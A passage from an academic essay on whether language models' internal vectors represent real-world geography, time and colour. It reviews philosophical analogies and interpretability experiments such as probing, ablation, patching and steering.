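The usual answer is that listeners bring more to testimony than a language model does. They can ask questions, compare witnesses and sometimes check for themselves. They also understand much of what they hear through direct experience. Someone who learns from a book that Timbuktu lies north of the Niger has probably seen a river and walked from one place to another. The lack of such experience seems to be the more serious problem for a model. A model might compare sources to some extent, since its training text contains many accounts of the same city, but it has no concepts from outside language to which it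 could connect a new place name. The parallel with testimony therefore shows that text can transmit content, but not that content can originate in text.

Maps provide a third parallel. Many seventeenth-century European maps showed California as an island because their makers had copied the mistake from older maps. The copies were wrong about California, and mapmakers eventually corrected the error. If a map represented whatever its maker had worked from, the copies would have been accurate, because they matched the older maps well.

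Suppose a museum prints a facsimile of one of these maps for historians of cartography. If the printer "corrected" California, the facsimile would be faulty. Two identical sheets can therefore have different targets, the coast of California in one case and an old map in the other, because people use them differently. Klein similarly argues that the ordinary notion of a map includes an interpretation that lets its users link it to the world. A bare data structure, such as a list, has no such link.

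So the copied map helps the case for distal content only if the vectors have the right kind of user. The network's later layers use the vectors, but those layers produce a probability for each possible next token. People who ask a chatbot about Warsaw care about the city, but they never see the vectors.

Even where a map differs from the land, it isn't always clear which one the text follows. The diagram of the London Underground distorts distances so that passengers can follow the lines more easily. In *A map of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared word vectors for the stations with both the diagram and the real geography, and found that the vectors fitted both. This is perhaps to be expected, as people write about stations both as places in the city and as stops on a line.

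### Models of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant looks to the people who make and use language models to determine what the models represent. He treats language models like scientific models or city maps, which people use to draw conclusions about something else, and considers three views of what makes something the target of a model or map.

Ruyant prefers norm views of representation to content views and intention views. On norm views, what a model represents depends on what it is appropriate to use the model for, and its makers, institutions or established practice can set these norms. On content views, a model represents something at least partly because the two resemble each other, which makes it hard to explain how a bad map can still be a map of its city. On intention views, a model represents whatever its user has in mind, so misuse would be impossible,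 but someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map.

He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its developers construct, unlike a natural class such as "English sentences". They filter out insults and text that differs too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, then tune the model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone chatting with the model is imagining how an appropriate conversation would go, and their imagination links the words to the real Warsaw. Taking the answer as a direct statement about the city would be a misuse, like using a map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels.

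Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that the models represent the world directly:

- Many tokens are fragments of words, and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a part of a thing.
- Developers train the models on text and not on "worldly" data such as measurements of molecules.
- Their makers call them models of language, not models of the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the map-like vectors only after the model had processed the whole name, so the point about fragments doesn't apply to them. The word "Warsaw" names the city even though the letter W doesn't stand for a part of it. The distinction between text and worldly data is not very sharp, since a table of measurements is also a record that somebody or something wrote down, and a gazetteer is a text full of measurements. Engineers chose the name "language model" to describe the task, so it probably doesn't settle what every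 internal state is about.

Ruyant's own account also gives the world a role, since he says that the norms for appropriate text include factual ones. If an appropriate answer to "Where is Warsaw?" must be true, Warsaw's location helps determine which texts are appropriate. And if many people routinely ask these models about the world, a view based on norms should allow that practice to become a norm too. Ruyant thinks that people mainly use the models to process language, and converse with them only playfully or as a means to an end. This empirical claim may become less true as habits change.

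He thus denies that the model, as a tool that people use, has direct distal content. His view is less relevant to whether an activation vector represents something for the rest of the network, because he sets aside the idea that the model is an agent with its own states.

### A map without a country

Middle-earth is a fictional land that exists only in descriptions. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, counted how often the names of its cities occurred together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The counts predicted the cities' longitudes and latitudes on the map of Middle-earth.

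The result shows that text about an invented place can produce a map-like arrangement, so such an arrangement is not enough to show that a model's vectors are about real places. Vectors for real places could still be about the places rather than their descriptions. A guidebook to Poland and an invented guidebook to Gondor could have the same layout and publisher, but only the first can be wrong about where a real town is. The difference comes from the source of the descriptions. The word counts for Polish cities depend on where those cities are, while the counts for Tolkien's places depend on maps he drew and then fitted the story to.

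One might test whether a language model distinguishes real places from fictional ones by applying a probe for real latitudes to the names of Tolkien's cities. If the vectors represent positions on the Earth, a model that represents Gondor as fictional should perhaps give its cities no latitude. But novels and atlases use different words, so a model that tracked only usage might separate real cities from fictional ones just as well. Gurnee and Tegmark's data contain only real places.

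Louwerse and Benesh also asked people to estimate where the cities are. Those who had read Tolkien's text and those who had memorised a map gave very similar estimates. The word counts predicted the readers' estimates better than the map learners' estimates. So people who learn about a place from text may rely partly on the same associations that a program can count.

The same seems to be true of real cities. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* defines a city's linguistic latitude from word vectors as

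cos(city, "North") − cos(city, "South")

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. Unlike the maps that Louwerse and Zwaan made from newspapers, this measure can tell which end is north. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, real latitude explained about 24 per cent of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude explained about 10 per cent of the variation in an equivalent measure for east and west.

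The researchers then showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian city names and asked which city was further north. The students were more accurate, and answered faster, when the cities were further apart. Real latitude predicted their accuracy better than linguistic latitude did, but linguistic latitude was the better predictor of their speed. A second experiment, in which students matched a name to a dot on a map of Italy, gave the same result, though linguistic latitude was only slightly better at predicting speed. We can't tell from this whether language shaped the students' mental maps or the mental maps of Italians shaped the language.

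Either way, the students were answering a question about Italy. Their knowledge resembled the statistics of Italian text, and some of it may well have come from those statistics, but nobody would say they were thinking about word counts. Their case is a good counterexample to the idea that a structure represents whatever explains its arrangement. But it depends on the students having understood the question and known what a city is, and a defender of the inheritance argument will say that a language model does neither.

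### Pooled perceptions and shared mistakes

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, have a more favourable view of what language passes on. In their framework, collective predictive coding, a language emerges as many people jointly try to make sense of what they each perceive. Each person has an internal state z based on their own senses, and the group settles on words that fit everyone's states as well as possible. In a simple version, the probability of a word w given the states of K people is

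P(w | z₁, …, z_K) ∝ P(w) · P(z₁ | w) · … · P(z_K | w)

Suppose two people are choosing between "hill" and "mountain" for a ridge, and both words are equally likely beforehand. One person's internal state fits "mountain" twice as well as "hill", and the other's fits "hill" 1.5 times as well as "mountain". Together, these give "mountain" odds of 2 to 1.5, or a probability of about 57 per cent. The two people can reach the same result by proposing words and accepting or rejecting them, without access to each other's internal states.

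On this account, a language model trained on human text learns a collective model of the world, based on what many people have sensed. Taniguchi and colleagues take this to mean that the language model represents the world only indirectly. That is compatible with distal content, just as a map that combines the reports of a hundred travellers is still a map of the country. But what the language model learns about the world depends on what people noticed.

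Pooling also affects where one should look for differences between the world and its descriptions. Suppose that each person's estimate of a city's latitude contains a shared error b and an individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + σ²/n

If people share a bias b of 2 degrees and their independent errors have a standard deviation σ of 3 degrees, the mean squared error is 13 square degrees for one person's estimate but only 4.09 for the average of a hundred. Averaging largely cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared bias. A model that learns from everyone's descriptions could therefore be more accurate than most of the people who wrote them, except where they all make the same mistake.

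People do make shared mistakes about geography. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found that people's judgements of the direction from one place to another are biased towards the direction between the larger political units that contain them. Most people think that Reno, Nevada, is northeast of San Diego, California, because Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is actually northwest of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe suggested that people explicitly store the spatial relation between two places only if both are in the same unit, and otherwise infer it from the relation between the units.

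A probe on a language model's vectors could show whether the model has inherited such mistakes. But a model that only sorts places into states or countries could make some of the same mistakes. The last column of the table shows the answers a model would give if its vectors encoded only the average position of each place's state, province or country.

| From – to | True direction | Common mistake | From average positions only |
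|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego – Reno | northwest | northeast | northeast |
| Portland (Oregon) – Toronto | southeast | northeast | northeast |
| Rome – Philadelphia | southwest | northwest | southwest |

People tend to imagine southern Europe as further south than the northern United States, so they wrongly place Philadelphia north of Rome. Sorting cities by region would give the right answer here, because Pennsylvania is slightly south of the middle of Italy. A model that put Reno east of San Diego might have inherited the mistake from people or might only be sorting. If it also put Philadelphia north of Rome, sorting alone would not explain it.

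Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put 14 such questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, ten times each. Seven were questions people would be expected to get wrong. GPT-4 answered 33 per cent of these correctly, compared with 86 per cent of the others. The other two models also did worse on the difficult questions. All three failed the Rome and Philadelphia question every time.

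Most of the wrong answers were not the mistake people make, even though this looks like an inherited bias. The models usually named the nearest of the four main directions, such as "east" for Toronto from Portland, which is nearly right because the true direction is only four degrees south of east. The questions chosen to trigger the bias often had small angles like this one, which made them harder regardless of any bias. GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of both cities and still got the direction wrong, so its problem was at least partly in comparing the locations.

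Fulman and colleagues tested models' answers rather than their vectors. The probes on Llama-2 7B typically missed by hundreds of kilometres, and Reno is only about 240 km further west than San Diego, so the probes were too coarse to decide a single pair. A proper test would need hundreds of pairs, with survey data on what people believe about each, including many pairs on which belief and sorting disagree.

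Even a clear match with people's mistakes would not show that the vectors represent people's beliefs. A student who thinks that Reno is east of San Diego has a false belief about Reno, not a true belief about what most people think. The same could be true of a model that learned the mistake from text.

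## Interventions on spatial, temporal and colour features

A probe might read a city's latitude from a part of the city's vector that later layers of the language model don't use. The latitude would then be idle, like the hues of neurons, and would fail the condition of causal sensitivity however well it matched the map. To test whether a feature is idle, researchers change it inside the model and check whether the output changes.

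A feature might be idle for ordinary reasons. Almost anything can follow "Warsaw", so the vector may carry information that isn't needed to predict the rest of the sentence. The probe may also have constructed the feature by adding up directions for separate countries, which Gurnee and Tegmark accept is possible for their own probes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose that the model does have a latitude direction u, a vector of length 1, along which Warsaw's activation h measures 52 and Madrid's measures 40. Researchers can edit it in three ways:

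- Ablation removes the feature, usually by setting it to zero: h′ = h − (h · u) u
- Patching replaces it with the value from another input: h′ = h + (h_Madrid · u − h · u) u
- Steering adds a chosen amount: h′ = h + αu

The latitude encoded along u for Warsaw becomes 0 after ablation, 40 after patching, and 62 after steering with α = 10. If the model then gives answers that fit the new value, later processing is sensitive to something along u.

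Steering along a latitude probe's direction could change a model's answers about location even if the model has no direction for latitude. If it has directions for countries instead, shifting Madrid's vector north along the probe's direction could increase the vector's Poland component and reduce its Spain component. The model might then place Madrid in Poland, just as it might if it used latitude.

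### Edits that leave the normal range

An edit can also change the output by disrupting the model. Later layers have learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce, and an edited activation may be unlike any of them. This is the main confound in intervention studies. It affects ablation because setting an activation to zero isn't always neutral. In the example, zero would put Warsaw on the equator, and a neuron that normally stays between 3 and 5 is as abnormal at 0 as at 8.

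Steering in a straight line has the same problem when a feature follows a curve. If four seasons lie on a circle, the straight line from winter to summer passes through the centre, where there is no season. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right average and spread. They then steered it in a straight line from activations for lists with an average of 300 towards those for lists with an average of 700. When the predictions centred on 500, their spread was much too wide. Steering along the curve of activations for the averages in between kept the spread closer to the correct value.

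*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares each edit with an equally long one in a random direction, which had much less effect. It also counts side effects, meaning questions about a third concept of the same kind that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change and spoiled 21 per cent of the other answers, while a rival method scored 0.35 and spoiled 19 per cent. Random directions are a rather lenient comparison, though. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, so an edit along it may do less damage than an equally long edit along a direction the model uses.

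When an edit makes a model more accurate, the effect is harder to explain as damage. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes such an edit to an older recurrent network. Researchers trained a probe to detect whether a verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted the activations the probe had identified, and the network made fewer mistakes.

### Moving cities towards and away from their true positions

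Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then adjusted each city's activation in small steps to move the probe's prediction either towards the city's true position or away from it.

In the researchers' first test, a separate classifier read the country from the model's last layer. It became more accurate when they moved cities towards the cities' true positions and less accurate when they moved them away, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its answer didn't change. This shows that the edit reaches the last layer. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, so the test doesn't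 show that GPT-Neo or DeBERTa uses the information.

The second test measured GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district and ended with "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name, in 80 steps, and checked whether the model's next word was the right country.

| Direction of edit | Change in accuracy | Change in the right answer's score before conversion to a probability |
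|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.0018 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true position | down to nearly zero | −9.25 |

The improvement amounts to fewer than two more correct answers per thousand cities. It recurred when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times, so it is probably not a fluke. They suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates added little, whereas destroying the coordinates ruined its answers.

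The off-range confound is another possible explanation. Edits towards the true position stop when they reach it, but edits away from it may continue without limit. Chen and colleagues used several kinds of probe and two measures of error. With the simplest combination, a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the error in a coordinate by 1 − c when the edit moves towards the true position and by 1 + c when it moves away, where c depends on the step size. If c were 0.1, 80 steps would shrink an error of 5 degrees to about 0.001 degrees, or enlarge it to more than 10,000 degrees. That is far outside the range of real latitudes, and an activation that extreme might ruin any answer. The other measure, distance over the globe, has a maximum, so it would limit the error, though not necessarily the disruption. Chen and colleagues also report no comparison with random noise for this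 test.

Even the small improvement doesn't show that GPT-Neo has a map. If the probe reads location from features for countries, then moving a Polish city towards its true coordinates strengthens the "Polish" feature, which makes "Poland" a more likely answer. At most, the experiment shows that the model uses each city's value by itself, since the task never requires it to relate two cities. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true country, but the true country is usually also the most likely next word.

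### Single neurons and the capitals of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark edited much less of the model. They looked for neurons in Llama-2 7B whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They set two "space neurons" and two "time neurons" to zero, one at a time. One was the time neuron that could change the decade the model gave for a famous song. They then listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most.

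For one space neuron, these passages were nearly all about climate, and in most of them the next token was part of a climate code such as "Aw", which stands for a kind of tropical climate. In the worst case, the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of its original value. This neuron's activity tracks location, but its main use may be to tell warm places from cold ones. For the other neuron, the next token was often "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the oldest cities there.

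The results for the song neuron are similar. In only two of the ten passages where removing it hurt prediction most did the model have to predict a date. In the others, it mostly had to predict the next part of a title or a name, such as the name of a band's third album. This makes sense if the model uses the period to narrow down which song or album the passage is about. A list of the ten worst cases can't show how much the neurons matter in general, but these results suggest that the model uses place and time to predict text. Each result concerns a single value. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the ablations only by how well the model predicted the next token in the text.

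In an experiment that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied relations between vectors. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to an activation that would otherwise have produced "Poland", and the model produced "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted that vector and added it in other contexts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

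The edit didn't always work. Often the capital only moved up in the model's ranking of possible next words, and in 37 per cent of cases the edit had no effect. The failure rate was lower for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Williams speculates that the model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland", in which case a relation between two vectors would affect the output. But the model could instead add a fixed vector that amounts to "name the capital", without comparing anything. In either case, the relation is political rather than spatial. The same vector leads from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing, although the capitals lie in quite different directions from the middles of their countries. The standard of success again doesn't separate the correct answer from the likely word, because the right capital is both.

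### Changing a birth year

Dates allow finer edits than countries because a date can be too early or too late by a little or a lot. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, prompted Llama 2 13B for facts such as birth years, populations and latitudes. They looked for directions in its activations that predicted its answers, whether or not they were correct. Seven directions together predicted the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91.

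They steered the model along one direction at a time while asking when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. Without any edit, the model correctly answers 1902. Here are the results for two of the directions, with the largest edit in each direction scaled to 1.

| Size of edit | Answer, first direction | Answer, fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
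| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| +0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The answers mostly move in the right direction, with rank correlations between edit and answer of 0.91 and 0.98 over all the edits. Disruption alone is unlikely to produce this much order. But the year 1619 is out of order, which suggests that some edits do more than shift a date.

Heinzerling and Inui had no principled way to choose the size of the edits, so they used the range of values they had observed along each direction. This rules out the most extreme edits, but because they add each edit to the existing activation, an activation that starts near the end of the range can still be pushed outside it. For Zittau, a German town, the unedited model gives a population of 40,000. Small upward edits raised the answer to 1.3 billion and larger ones to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and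 the world. The edits may therefore have produced familiar figures rather than the populations of larger towns.

The birth-year result is good evidence that the model uses single values along these directions. Heinzerling and Inui measured success by whether larger edits produced later years. This standard is internal to the model and does not depend on Popper's actual birth year or the most likely text about him.

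El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, used a similar method on comparisons. They asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and shifted the model's activation for the second person along the birth-year direction. This changed more yes-or-no answers than shifting it in a random direction. They found the same for years of death, and similar results for years of birth in two other models. The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because the model had already passed the information on before the later layers.

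Intervening on the latitude direction had about as much effect as intervening on a random direction, although a probe could predict latitude with an R² above 0.8. Even with the best prompt, the model answered only 56 per cent of latitude comparisons correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for years and 50 per cent for guessing. This is a fairly clear case of a feature that a probe can read easily but that the model hardly uses for the task.

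Of this work, the birth-year experiment comes closest to the test in which a researcher raises Madrid's latitude and leaves Warsaw's alone. It gives some evidence that the model uses relations between values, as Artiga's DEF2 requires. But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted changes in either direction, though making Messi younger should change some answers, and only from "no" to "yes". They also didn't try shifting both people's birth years by the same amount, which should leave the answers unchanged if the model compares the years. Their score measures change rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the answers match the facts or likely text.

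### How Llama adds months

Days and months form circles in language models. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues overwrote a model's activations with points on its circle of weekdays. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an early sign that edits that follow such a shape change the output in an orderly way. The experiment doesn't show that models calculate by moving around these circles, for example by going halfway round from August to find the month six months later. A model could respond to a point on the circle and still do its calculation somewhere else.

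Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does this. They asked it questions such as "what is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

To locate the calculation, the researchers patched a few directions from one question into another. If they took the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. Just before one step in layer 18, such patches worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could now patch the answer itself. So this step must combine the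 month with the number of months to add. Yet a probe found no circle of months there. A circle was present at the word "August" throughout, but at the end of the question, where the calculation takes place, it appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

Instead, the model treats August as the number 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between months and ordinary sums:

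- From the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the patch should produce February. Patches of this kind worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without any edit.
- From "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the patch should produce 14. The model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month.

The second kind of patch also separates sums that end in the same month. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March. The patched model gave different numbers for them, so it can't have been using the circle. For questions the model got wrong, the patch still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". The mistake must usually have come afterwards, in converting the sum to a month, here June.

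The model does use circles for the addition, but they belong to our decimal number system. For a sum n, it has pairs of features of the form

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers. For 14, the pair with period 2 indicates an even number, the pair with period 10 indicates a last digit of 4, and longer periods help to distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that part of layer 18, do most of this work. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they set all the others in that part of the layer to zero instead, it fell only to 86 per cent.

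They also steered the answers using these features, but had to make the features ten times as strong as normal. The patches are better evidence because they use values that the model itself produced, rather than values well outside the normal range.

The result depends on two values, the month and the number to add. By Shea's standard, though, adding two values doesn't make any relation between them a representation, and the distance from August to February on the circle isn't used in the sum. Feucht and colleagues scored the patches by whether the answer was arithmetically correct, which is a fact about the calendar or numbers rather than text. The circle may still matter before or after the addition, since they did not study how the model turns a sum back into a month. They tested only one model and did not ask it how far apart two months are, a question for which a circle might be more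 useful.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues asked the same model similar questions but examined a later layer, 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, which gave one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on, and fitted a smooth curve through these points. Steering along a fitted curve or surface is called manifold steering.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model puts most of its probability on Friday and a little on Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring answers produce overlapping outputs. They measured the difference between two outputs p and q with the Hellinger distance:

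d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

Suppose the model always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right day and 0.1 to each neighbouring day. The distance between its outputs is 0.66 for Friday and Saturday, 0.95 for Friday and Sunday, and 1, the maximum, for Friday and Monday. Adding up small steps of this kind along the curve instead gives a distance that keeps growing as the days get further apart.

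The next table shows how well distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlated with distances along the output curve. The last two columns show how far the model's outputs deviated from its natural outputs when the researchers steered it along each kind of path. Lower deviations are better, and the scale has no natural unit.

| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curve | Straying, straight line |
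|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less remarkable than they look, because distances along any two curves that pass through the ages in the same order with fairly even steps will agree almost perfectly. The comparison also favours the curve, because the researchers compared both kinds of activation distance only with distance along a curve, not with straight-line distance between outputs.

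The steering results are more informative. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Some of this follows from the method, since the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday and the straight line doesn't. But points on the curve between these averages also gave natural mixtures of neighbouring days, which the fitting didn't guarantee.

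Wurgaft and colleagues then chose a path through natural outputs and used a program to search for activations that would produce it, without giving the program the activation curve. The activations it found followed the curve fairly well. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and for months it was 0.75, compared with 0.32. The match for ages was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

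They also tested a layout that the model could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk across the grid, written as a list of those words. The activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row, and steering along the other axis did the reverse.

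This need not contradict Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model treated months as numbers rather than points on a circle, because the two studies looked at different stages of the computation. The circle of answers appears in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28, where the answer is nearly ready. Their results show that the circle affects which day the model names, but don't show that the model uses the circle to work out the right day.

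The interventions also do not show that the model uses relations between states. Each edit sets one activation, and the output depends on where that activation lies. Similarly, bee dances that are alike have similar meanings, but nothing compares one dance with another. An edit also counts as successful if the resulting output resembles the model's own unedited outputs. A model that had learned the days in the wrong order could score just as well, so the score does not depend on the real week or on what people are likely to write about it.

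### The missing test for colour

No published study seems to have edited hue or lightness features in a text-trained model and measured the effect. In one of the most recent studies, Loyola and colleagues compare colour geometry across layers using probes and correlations, and leave patching and ablation to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the modest match between colour words and CIELAB affects what these models write.

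Researchers have also edited colour representations in models that take both images and text. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop test, in which the colour of a printed word may conflict with its meaning, as when "red" appears in blue. Edits to the colour alone succeeded in 37 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. When the edits also changed the word, editing the colour added almost nothing. Because these models were trained on colour images, such experiments cannot show what a model can learn about colour from text alone.

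*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) describes a problem that a test on text-trained models would have to avoid. Its experiment replaced a model's internal states for a patch of one colour with a vector for another colour's name, then asked the model which colours were in the picture. If the inserted vector comes from the word "green", the model may answer "green" only because the edit makes that word more likely.

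The answer should therefore be something other than a colour word. Researchers could tell a model that a scarf is navy and a coat is teal, then ask which is darker. The answer should change from the scarf to the coat if they raise the lightness of "navy" above that of "teal", but stay the same if they raise both equally. This would test whether the model compares the two values. They could also score the answers against people's judgements of the actual colours. To detect general disruption, they would need random edits of the same length and questions about other properties, such as which garment is warmer. They should probably start with the earliest layers, where the match with CIELAB is often best.

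Hue would allow a further test, because the middle of the colour circle corresponds to grey, whereas the middle of a circle of weekdays corresponds to no day. In CIELAB, a straight line from red to green passes close to grey. If a model's colour vectors shared this layout, moving "red" halfway to "green" in a straight line should make the model treat the colour as dull or greyish, and moving it round the circle should make the model treat it as yellow. If the model had only a ring of associated colour names, the straight-line move would not be expected to produce grey.

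## Which correspondence explains success: prediction, truth and training history

If editing a language model's activations changes its answers in an orderly way, the model is using those activations. But the activations may match both the world and the text, and the edit doesn't show which match explains the model's success. According to Williams, such a structure represents whichever domain it has to match for the model to succeed at its task. We therefore need to know what the task is to tell whether the structure represents the world or the text.

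A language model's success can be described in at least two ways. If the model's task is to answer questions, "Warsaw" is a successful reply to a question about Poland's capital only if Warsaw is the capital. If its task is to predict text, "Warsaw" succeeds if it is the word people are most likely to write next.

Williams separates the two descriptions with an imaginary case. Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model. For a while hardly anyone hears the news, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model does the same, and its answer is now false but still the best prediction.

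Suppose the model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" using a relation between their vectors. After the capital moves, this relation no longer matches the political facts, but it still matches what people write. The mismatch with the facts explains a failure if the model's task is to answer correctly, but the model hasn't failed if its task is to predict text.

### What training rewards

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to work out its task. A frog that snaps at a speck of soot has failed, because the habit of snapping at small black things persisted by catching flies. For language models, a sentence's likelihood and its truth often go together, so the question is which of the two led training to reinforce the model's behaviour.

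In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the answer seems clear. Let q_i be the share of texts that continue a passage with word i, and p_i the probability that the model gives to that word. Training reduces the average loss

L = −Σ q_i log p_i

which is smallest when every p_i equals q_i. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the continuation is true. Suppose that news of the move has reached a tenth of the texts, so 90 per cent still say "Warsaw" and 10 per cent say "Kraków". A model that matches these shares has a loss of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the true answer, "Kraków", a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 2.08, and further training would push it back towards "Warsaw". Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, agree that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth.

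Most chatbots then go through fine-tuning. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers typically ask the raters to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, so raters can reject an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that fine-tuned models can acquire the task of giving true answers, whereas models with only pretraining have the task of producing probable text.

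One odd consequence is that the same answer, "Warsaw", would count as a success before fine-tuning and a failure after it, even if fine-tuning left the vectors for Polish cities almost unchanged. This also affects how to interpret the evidence, because Gurnee and Tegmark's probes and many of the other studies used models that had only been pretrained.

### Using facts to predict text

A model's overall task doesn't settle what its parts represent. Natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals survive, but a heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might contain a structure whose function is to match the world.

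Williams gives the example of a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model could use the truth to predict a false answer, by starting from the actual capital and adjusting towards the kind of mistake such a person would make. But it could also rely directly on which names tend to follow which in such passages, without tracking the actual capitals.

The first method might save space. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 kinds of writer, each of which gets five capitals wrong. Storing every writer's answers separately would take 10,000 entries, while one list of capitals plus the exceptions would take 200 + 250 = 450. Training might favour the list because a model has limited room. However, the shared list could instead contain what most people say, with exceptions for experts, and it would match the list of capitals for nearly every country. The saving is therefore a reason to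 expect a common structure behind many texts, but not to think that this structure is about the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between unobserved states and produces visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The transformers received only the symbols, but their activations formed a geometric layout of the probabilities of the hidden states. The activations also contained information about symbols beyond the next one. This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce a structure that tracks the source of the data. But, as with the random walkers on a grid, the activations might be about future symbols and not the source.

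Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's proximate function, and say it can give rise to an ultimate function that concerns something beyond text. They tentatively hold that pretraining alone can produce such a function, and find this most plausible in domains with formal rules, such as board games. Geography has no comparable rules from which a model could deduce where Warsaw is.

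### Truth or the raters' beliefs

Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from these theories. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through many intermediate steps, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that text-trained models can meet both conditions.

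Their main argument for the second condition is based on fine-tuning. If an internal state helps the model give true answers, it survives fine-tuning because of the information it carries. When such a model gives a false answer, it fails at one of its functions and misrepresents the world. The internal state need not be accurate very often. Prey animals regularly react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, but their internal alarm states are still about predators.

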